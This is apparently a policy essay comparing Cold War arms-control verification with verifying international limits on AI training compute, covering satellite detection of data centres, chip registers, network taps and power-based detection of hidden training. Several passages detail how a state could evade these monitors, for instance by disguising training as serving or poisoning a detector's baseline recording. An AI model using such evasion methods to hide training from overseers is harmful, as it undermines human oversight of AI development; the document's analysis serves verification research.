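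With the invented values S = 20, G = 100 and k = 5, the condition holds when τ is at least 17 per cent if a year's work has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least 69 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent. In this example, doubling the speed of the project quadruples the monitoring the agreement needs. A large radar takes years to build in the open, so modest monitoring can be enough, but a state can convert a factory indoors and much faster.

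In the model, everyone also learns of a new weapon as soon as it exists. This is reasonable for a radar but wrong for Biopreparat, which ran for fifteen years before anyone outside could describe it. If a finished weapon can also stay secret, the cheater risks less and monitoring has to be even better.

Monitoring an arms treaty must reveal enough to detect cheating without exposing too much about a state's other secrets. If states can detect cheating with their own satellites and spies, Coe and Vaynman expect an agreement without inspections. If they can't, the agreement needs inspections that meet both conditions. Where no such inspections are possible, Coe and Vaynman expect no agreement.

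For the ABM Treaty, this reasoning predicts a deal that relies on national technical means, which is what the two governments signed. It predicts no deal on biological weapons, because satellites could not reveal the purpose of work inside a laboratory and inspections would have been especially risky for the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst in closed states where the military runs the relevant sites, since inspectors there can accidentally discover many other secrets. Stepnogorsk, for example, also had a uranium industry.

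The Convention exists nonetheless. The United States was disarming anyway, so it did not need the assurance that the model assumes a state will demand. Vaynman and Volpe count the Convention as support for their theory because its verification problems made it a flawed agreement. That description is fair, but the theory is hard to refute if both a missing treaty and a weak one confirm it.

The two articles also differ over what made agreements on missiles possible. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from similar pads, but by 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets looked different. Detecting the Krasnoyarsk radar required both American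 satellites that could photograph the site and a structure that analysts could recognise.

The United States faced this trade-off too. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write in their history of the Soviet programme that the American government passed up a chance to seek inspections under the Convention in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. Pasechnik had already described Biopreparat by then. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) adds that later talks on a verification protocol failed partly for ordinary political reasons, including disputes over export controls. Daley thinks the nature of biotechnology made those disputes harder to settle but didn't cause all of them.

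### Would inspections have exposed Biopreparat?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) says that the Convention's failure to detect the Soviet programme exposed "potential weaknesses" relating to its lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting. This is more cautious than the common claim that the Convention failed because it had no inspections.

The ABM Treaty had no inspections either, and American analysts still found the radar. The visits to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 produced strong suspicions but no proof. The visitors had weak powers and saw each institute only once, so this doesn't show that a permanent system would have failed. Suppose that each visit has a 5 per cent chance of producing a slip like the Koltsovo technician's remark about smallpox, and that inspectors make four visits a year for fifteen years:

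1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

On these invented figures, at least one slip is very likely. But the hosts would have learned from their mistakes, and a slip that senior officials contradict is not proof.

Iraq is a better test, because UN inspectors there had most of the powers that the Convention lacks. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice, question staff, take samples, copy records and fly over the country. Iraq was under sanctions throughout. David Kelly, who had toured the Soviet institutes that January, led the first biological team in August.

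Iraqi officials admitted only to some military research. They said a large plant at Al Hakam, south-west of Baghdad, made animal feed. Inspectors visited it in 1991 and went back repeatedly, but for years could not prove that it had made biological agents.

Trade records gave them their best evidence. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, in the late 1980s. Iraqi officials said that it was for hospital tests, but the country's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year:

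39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg per year = 195 years' supply

About 17 tonnes of Iraq's growth medium, which keeps for only a few years, were missing. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably used some of it to make biological weapons agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing the agents but denied putting them into weapons.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in August. Within weeks Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and handed over many documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm. Coe and Vaynman write that most of the biological programme was discovered only after this defection. That seems to give the inspectors too little credit, since Iraq had admitted producing the agents more than a month earlier. But the inspectors did need the defection,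 or Iraq's fear of what Kamel would say, to learn about the weapons themselves.

Inspectors therefore needed almost four years to get a partial admission from Iraq, a defeated country under sanctions, even with powers that no state would have accepted voluntarily in 1972. The decisive evidence also came from outside the buildings. It concerned quantity, which Article I of the Convention mentions alongside purpose, and it was persuasive because Iraq had so little legitimate use for the material. The same 39 tonnes would have proved much less against Biopreparat, which supplied vaccines to a country of more than 280 million people and depended less on foreign suppliers. Inspections would probably have made the Soviet programme more expensive and riskier to run, but it is uncertain whether they would have exposed it before 1989. Insisting on them would probably have prevented the Convention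 altogether, because the Soviet Union refused to accept verification clauses.

Iraq also shows how hard it is to establish a state's innocence after it has been caught lying. Coe and Vaynman cite American investigators who later found that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to resume them. American intelligence nevertheless concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the work was continuing. It had little direct evidence, but analysts did not expect much because Iraq was so practised at concealment. Iraq was also obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Saddam was largely protecting himself.

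### The violations nobody knows about

The radar and the weapons programme are famous because the Soviet Union was caught. Two exposed violations could mean that states cheated twice and were caught both times, or equally that they cheated twenty times and were caught twice. More detail about the two known cases can't settle which is closer to the truth. The cases also differ in technology, treaty wording and methods of concealment, so they can suggest reasons for the different outcomes but can't show how much each one mattered.

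A wider count helps a little. In their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays published by NTI, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite what they describe as the most comprehensive unclassified study of the subject. It lists 44 countries that others have suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915:

| Finding | Countries |
|---|---|
| Had or probably had a programme | 23 |
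| Only considered one | 3 |
| Probably never had one | 18 |

Suspicion was thus a poor guide, since 21 of the 44 suspected countries, or 48 per cent, probably never had a programme. That figure depends on a good deal of judgement, and the list can't include a country that kept its programme so secret that nobody suspected it. The list also counts programmes rather than treaty violations, and having biological weapons broke no general treaty before 1975.

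Most of the 23 had abandoned their programmes by the time they joined the Convention. The Soviet Union, which expanded its programme while signing, was unusual among the known cases. The Convention didn't necessarily make the others stop. Britain had given up its offensive work in the 1950s, and Nixon had renounced the American programme before the treaty existed. Governments that no longer want a weapon will keep a promise not to have it even if nobody checks, so their compliance is weak evidence of how the Convention would restrain a government that still wants one.

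## Finding an undeclared AI data centre

A secret site for training AI models would be more like the Krasnoyarsk radar than a Biopreparat institute. It would need a large building, a large power supply and a lot of outdoor equipment, and satellites could photograph its construction. How hard it would be to hide depends mostly on how many chips the training needs.

### How large a site does a training run need?

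A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and developers measure it in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. They spread the work over thousands of specialised chips. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Suppose that each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second without long stoppages, and that each chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts. For 10,000 chips and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

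10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

10,000 × 1.3 kW = 13 MW

| Chips | Power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares draft agreements that would ban training outright above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A government would need about 100,000 chips to break the highest limit within a year, but it could break the lowest in a month with 1,000.

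The assumed speed is probably on the low side. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research institute tracks data centres, gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, the format it believes most leading developers train in. The assumed 400 trillion is only 20 per cent of that. A developer who reached 40 per cent would halve every time in the table. Breakdowns work in the other direction. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

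The power figure comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about 100 MW, and Teague and colleagues estimate 150 MW including the network. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 per cent, so a site with 10,000 chips might draw 16 to 20 MW from the grid.

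Even so, a 13 MW site would be tiny by current standards. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs models for the developer Anthropic, as the largest known AI data centre by power, at 1,037 MW, or about 80 times as much. It has overtaken Colossus 2 in Memphis, which was the largest in early September 2026 at 946 MW. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, equal to about 1.1 million H100s. If its owner used all of it for one training run, the run could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

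A patient cheater therefore has an advantage. Running 10,000 chips for 290 days takes the same electricity as running 100,000 for 29 days, about 90 gigawatt-hours, but needs only a tenth of the power supply and cooling equipment. However, rivals may be ahead by the time the model is ready, and the cheater has to keep the secret ten times as long.

### What satellites have shown

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or next to the building. Epoch AI looks for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The combination usually distinguishes a modern AI data centre from other large buildings, such as factories, which may have a substation, and hospitals, which have generators.

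The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of how much power the computers use. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and calculated from their size that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW. Most estimates are less exact, and Epoch thinks about four in five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Its error was much larger at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size.

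A 40 per cent error in estimating a secret site's power would not matter much to someone enforcing a treaty, because a 100 MW site is as much of a problem as a 140 MW one, but missing the site would matter far more.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how well satellite pictures can check companies' claims. Its first case was a 100 MW data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite picture from the day before showed the disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures",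 but the data centre's opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

An earlier picture of the Ajman site, taken in May 2024, is more relevant to a secret project. Five months before the announcement, the site had two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Nobody could have identified a data centre from that picture. American analysts looking at Siberia before 1983 may have had the same difficulty identifying the radar from its foundations.

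The second case was xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of one large substation, 150 MW. Later pictures showed a third substation of about the same size, so the study estimated that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcements broadly confirmed this. An estimate based on the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW.

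Photographs of the Memphis site also revealed a breach of the rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but a photographer counted 35 in April 2025. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. However, the photographer counted the turbines from an aeroplane, and a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to allow such a flight.

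### Sites nobody announces

Both case studies started from a known address. The Federation's study concludes that satellites are better for following construction than for finding unknown data centres, because even very large ones can look like ordinary industrial buildings. Epoch's experience is a little more encouraging. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched pictures of the area and recognised the site because its buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While examining a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. But in each case they already knew roughly where to look from a company or a newspaper.

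Epoch's database covers 96 sites, most of them in the United States. Epoch estimates that these hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten gave only 15 per cent in July 2026, probably from an older edition of the database. The gaps in coverage do not prove that satellites failed, because Epoch is a small organisation that concentrates on the largest sites, and intelligence agencies have better cameras and more analysts. But Epoch has also had help from company announcements, public permits and an industry that talks openly, all of which a government building in secret would withhold.

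Some data centres are hard to recognise even in a good picture. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, though a single data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

A data centre's size affects how easily it can be found more than its design does. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, which draw around 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. Other buildings of that size are normally too small to need cooling towers, so a data centre's towers stand out. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket.

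Their threshold is based on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer wrote a program to classify buildings in satellite pictures. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. But recognising a data centre in a test set is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a country had a million smaller commercial buildings and 3 per cent had cooling towers, analysts would start with 30,000 candidates.

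A search for undeclared data centres would also find many innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, made with 70 per cent confidence, that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. That was probably an undercount even then, and the industry has built a great deal since. No newer count seems to exist. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had only a handful of large early-warning radars, so a new one was bound to attract attention.

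Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could keep a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The best time to look would still be during construction, as it was at Krasnoyarsk. Teague and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about undersea data centres. Analysts would have less time, however, because a typical data centre takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, whereas the Krasnoyarsk radar went undetected for almost four years after the Soviet government approved its site. Modern satellites partly make up for this, since anyone can now get frequent free pictures at ten metres per pixel, as sharp as those buyers got from the SPOT satellite in 1987.

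### Counting chips

Because buildings are so hard to find, Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips. Most data centres don't do AI work, and some run classified government networks that no state would want inspectors to visit. An agreement would restrict the chips themselves, and few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at fewer than twenty factories could therefore record new AI chips as they were made. Owners would have to register where they kept their chips and report every sale.

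Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also base their scheme on accounting for chips. They considered tracking electricity or algorithms instead, but electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm takes up almost no space. They consider satellite pictures and public information useful supplements, but too weak to be a main line of verification.

A register would work well for future chips but poorly for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

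Most of the missing chips are probably doing ordinary work for companies whose purchases nobody recorded. But a million chips would be enough for a hundred secret sites of 10,000 each. To rule out even one such site, the records would have to be accurate to one chip in about 2,000:

10,000 ÷ 20,200,000 ≈ 0.05 per cent

The records would also have to show where the chips are, since a company that owns half a million may keep them in dozens of buildings. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register in under a year. They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and call their assumptions very optimistic.

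### Electricity and money

A data centre training a model uses a large, steady amount of electricity day and night, unlike an office or a shop. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists energy monitoring among the national technical means, which a state can use without the other side's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful, because detailed consumption records belong to the utilities. A state that controls its utilities could withhold or falsify the records.

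Even accurate electricity records would leave many candidate sites, because smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider that too little to reveal a secret site. A government could also generate the electricity itself. Power data is most useful for checking a building that analysts already suspect. They would have reason to investigate a warehouse that draws 13 MW at four in the morning, for example.

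Spending might be easier to trace. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including the chips. At that rate, a 1.3 MW site costs about $50 million, a 13 MW site about $500 million, and a 130 MW site about $5 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for purchases of chips, other components and raw materials. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds chip rentals and hiring. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes adapting banks' anti-money-laundering methods. It also mentions that acquaintances of the writer in Ukraine built a tool to estimate the country's computing capacity from its public procurement website.

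UN inspectors in Iraq got their best early evidence this way, from records of imported growth medium that the country had little legitimate use for. That case suggests financial intelligence would work in a country with a small AI industry, which would have trouble explaining why it had imported 10,000 advanced chips. It would work less well in the United States or China, where an extra half a billion dollars would barely show among the sums companies already spend on data centres. China also has its own chip makers.

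### Scattered sites and shrinking requirements

The calculations so far assume one large site, but developers are getting better at training a model across several. Google used multiple data centres for its first Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 chips, split among twenty sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, making it too small for satellites to pick out reliably. If splitting the chips made training 30 per cent slower, a 29-day run would take 38 days.

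Spreading the work also creates more places for something to go wrong. If each of the twenty sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that someone would find at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that illicit training spread across several sites would be highly unlikely to stay secret. The sites would have to exchange data, so inspectors who reached one might be able to trace the others. Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic and thought a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips. The two views are compatible because MIRI assumes an agreement that gives inspectors the right to enter suspect sites, where they might trace network connections that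 satellites cannot follow.

Falling requirements for computation and power are a more lasting problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A cheater could then train it in a month with 1,000 chips instead of the 100,000 needed now. Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient. Colossus 2 draws about 850 watts for each H100's worth of computing, compared with 1,300 for the H100 itself.

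Governments could lower the limit as requirements fell, but they would then have to look for ever smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could restrict a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while others prepare defences against what those systems can do.

An agreement might slow the fall by restricting research on better algorithms, but this research is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He calls that amount of computing "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory that wanted to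 compete with the best models would eventually need many more chips.

### Where the radar comparison fails

The ABM Treaty made the Krasnoyarsk radar's location a violation in itself, unless the Soviet Union could show that an exception applied. An AI agreement could similarly require every large collection of AI chips to be at a declared site, so that an undeclared one would break the agreement whatever its owner was computing. Koopmanschap and Barten start from much the same principle, that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement should be under control. But the radar was visible in a photograph, whereas someone would have to go inside a data centre to check whether it contained AI chips.

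The radar was also useless until it was finished, and the Soviet Union never finished it, so the United States could argue about it for six years without facing the danger it feared. But on the figures above, 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The owner could then copy the model elsewhere, and closing the data centre would not undo the violation. Building a new data centre takes long enough to give some warning, but a government might instead use an existing one, where the same chips can serve customers one month and train a forbidden model the next. Declared sites therefore need checks of their own.

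Chips, unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, can also be moved to another site. Nitze and Timbie's two tests for the radar site were that no forbidden capability remained and that nobody could restore it quickly. An empty data centre would pass the first test but could easily fail the second, because the computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost and the owner could install it in another building. To pass both, the owner would have to hand over or destroy the chips, and inspectors would need to know how many there had been.

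## Detecting forbidden training inside permitted computing

A government would not need a secret building to train a forbidden AI model if it could use a data centre it had already declared. Satellite pictures would show the same roof and cooling equipment whatever the chips were doing. Of the ways to break an AI agreement, this most resembles Biopreparat, whose factories made real medicines and were kept ready to make weapons.

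*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares inspecting AI with inspecting for chemical weapons. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. A cluster of AI chips can train medical models or cyberweapons, so finding the chips does not prove a violation.

A data centre can also switch between permitted and forbidden work faster than a factory can, because the operator only has to load different software, and the work leaves no residue to swab. But an inspector who has the same program and inputs can repeat a computation and compare the results. When staff in Leningrad told visitors in 1991 that their milling machines ground salt, the visitors could not check this by rerunning the previous year's work.

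### What would count as forbidden training

Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, while serving the model to users does not. In a training step, the chips compute an output, calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and then update the parameters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that the last two stages don't occur in serving.

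That distinction is clear for a single step but less so for a whole project. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and developers update it according to how well those answers score. Much of the computation is the same as in serving customers. An agreement that counted only the updates would miss most of this work, and one that counted all the answers generated for training would need a way to distinguish them from answers to customers.

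A developer could also evade a limit on individual training runs by training the same model repeatedly. If an agreement banned any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model twenty times in succession, using 9 × 10²³ FLOP each time, and reach 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without an illegal run. If the limit instead covered all the computation ever used to train a model, nobody could lawfully train a model that already exceeded it, even to correct a dangerous fault. Negotiators would probably need a separate, smaller allowance for further training, and a record of which model each new one came from.

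*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a draft agreement led by the United States and China.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

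Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 400 trillion operations a second for each chip, a group of that size would reach the lower threshold in under three weeks:

10²² ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

It would need about five years to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum they would allow. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. For the second reason, they would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) or makes the agreement harder to verify.

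The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to define. A more efficient training method could make a medical model cheaper or a forbidden model possible, and the scientist who invents it may not know which it will do. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention had a similar problem and left research out of the ban. MIRI can't easily do the same, because unrestricted research would gradually make the FLOP limits useless.

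### Banning a purpose or a quantity

The Convention's ban depends mainly on purpose. A FLOP limit is more like the ABM Treaty's ceiling on radar power, since an inspector can apply it without knowing anyone's intentions. This makes a cover story less useful, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would break Scher and colleagues' limit even if its owner truthfully said it was for cancer research.

This advantage depends on having few exemptions. The two governments argued for years about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar because the ABM Treaty exempted space-tracking radars. An AI agreement that exempted medical or safety research would lead to the same kind of argument, but one without exemptions would forbid some harmless and useful work.

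A numerical limit also goes out of date as algorithms improve. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without a new training run by reasoning for longer when it answers. A ban based on purpose stays relevant for longer. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, covers genetically engineered microbes, which nobody had made when it opened for signature.

Even with a numerical limit, inspectors would have to know what kind of work the chips were doing. A declared site with 10,000 H100s performs 10²⁴ operations about every three days, and it could lawfully be using all of them to answer customers' queries.

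### Checking one data centre

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must check both that the declared work was what the operator says it was and that the data centre did nothing else. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya, also at MIRI, describes one way to do both. Cankaya assumes that the operator's government wants to hide forbidden work and that the inspectors' government wants to steal secrets.

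#### Committing to a record

Devices called network taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. They turn each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data. The operator keeps the data, with a list of what each part of it was. Any change to the data would change the hash, so the operator cannot alter the data later without the inspectors noticing a mismatch.

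For thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American arms inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. They were looking for a missile, whereas a trained model leaves a data centre as a stream of bits like any other.

A tap also cannot detect work whose results never leave the cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that their version does not directly prevent secret computation and only makes it harder to get the results out. An operator might still smuggle them out by radio, through the power lines or on a disk, so the design also needs guards and sensors.

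#### Re-running samples

The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed facility inside the data centre. Separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the declared computation. If their results match, the facility releases only a short verdict.

Sampling keeps this affordable. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the inspectors check 3,000, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

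1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same number of checks works for a site of any size, but 0.1 per cent of a big site's computation is a lot. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations in a year at the assumed speed, and 0.1 per cent of that is fourteen times Scher and colleagues' upper limit. If each record covers the same amount of computation, inspectors would need about 42,000 checks a year for a 95 per cent chance of catching a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which seems manageable for an automated system.

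Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different result. Cankaya says operators can solve this by recording details such as the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chips processed together. A mismatch could still come from a faulty memory chip, and he cites the mistaken American judgement about Iraq's weapons as a warning against treating every anomaly as cheating.

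Inspectors can find false entries in the record by re-running samples, but no number of samples will reveal a training run that the operator never recorded.

#### Looking for unrecorded work

To find unrecorded work, inspectors have to compare the record with something the operator can't edit. They could check whether the declared work explains all the traffic through the taps, but much of that traffic is routine, such as logins and file transfers. Cankaya leaves open how much of it an operator could account for.

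Power is another possibility, because every operation uses energy:

total energy = declared operations × energy per operation + hidden operations × energy per operation + overheads

Inspectors can measure the total energy used and know the number of declared operations. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheater can run the declared work with less energy than the inspectors assume and use the difference for hidden work.

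*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden work a power meter could miss on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 0.059 if inspectors could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepted other restrictions.

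Even that leaves a gap, because 5.9 per cent of capacity on a site with 10,000 H100s is equivalent to 590 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks. The calculation also assumes that all the declared work took place, so it relies on the re-run samples to show that the operator hasn't invented customers.

### Recognising training from its power use

Inspectors could look for the pattern that training makes in power use, instead of adding up the energy. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their program told training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

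Disguised training was harder to recognise. The best disguise updated only a small add-on to the model and mixed these updates with ordinary serving. A program trained on other disguises detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even successful hiding would delay a cheater.

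A cheater can always invent a disguise that the program wasn't trained to recognise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a detector only on the declared work and had it flag everything else. In November 2026 he reported that it caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among serving, typically within three seconds.

The detector's weak point is its reliance on a recording of normal work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. The detector used 340 short samples to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to these, the detector missed every part of a run in which training and serving shared the chip, and it raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. A real operator would have a strong incentive to stage the recording, much as Alibek's task force prepared Biopreparat's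 institutes for foreign visitors. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and then test the detector with disguised training of their own.

The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for most of that time. That rate is excellent for one chip, but 10,000 separate detectors with the same rate would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want anomalies in computing data to trigger inspections automatically, because governments hesitate to accuse a country with powerful friends. Inspectors could not keep up with that many alarms. They could monitor a sample of chips or require several alarms together, but either would make a small training run more likely to go undetected.

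One meter for the whole building would produce fewer alarms. Thousands of chips training a model together work and pause in step, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a way to detect this pattern, using simulated data. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the periods without a large run. With the most effective disguise, 13 per cent of runs escaped detection for a whole day, but in small experiments that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model.

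These results still need testing on a real building. A large battery could smooth out the rhythm. The method also can't show whether a run exceeds a legal limit, which is a serious drawback for an agreement that forbids only large runs.

### What existed by late 2026

In 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get around the technical checks until researchers made substantial progress. Researchers have since made some of that progress in experiments, mostly on single chips. Some AI chips, including the H100, also contain secure areas that could one day be used to prove to an outsider what the chips had run. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an assessment that detailed checks of this kind are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data".

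| Part of the check | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use, including at the Frankfurt stock exchange. The version for rival governments is a design |
| Exact repetition of a computation | Cankaya reports doing it for a model with four billion parameters, using slow software |
| Sealed facility for re-running samples | A design. Researchers have built simpler systems for checking nuclear warheads |
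| Estimating hidden work from total energy | Measurements on A100 chips |
| Recognising training from its power use | Experiments on one H200 and simulations of a data centre |
| Secure areas inside chips | On sale, but not yet sufficient for detailed checks |

### Better monitoring reveals more secrets

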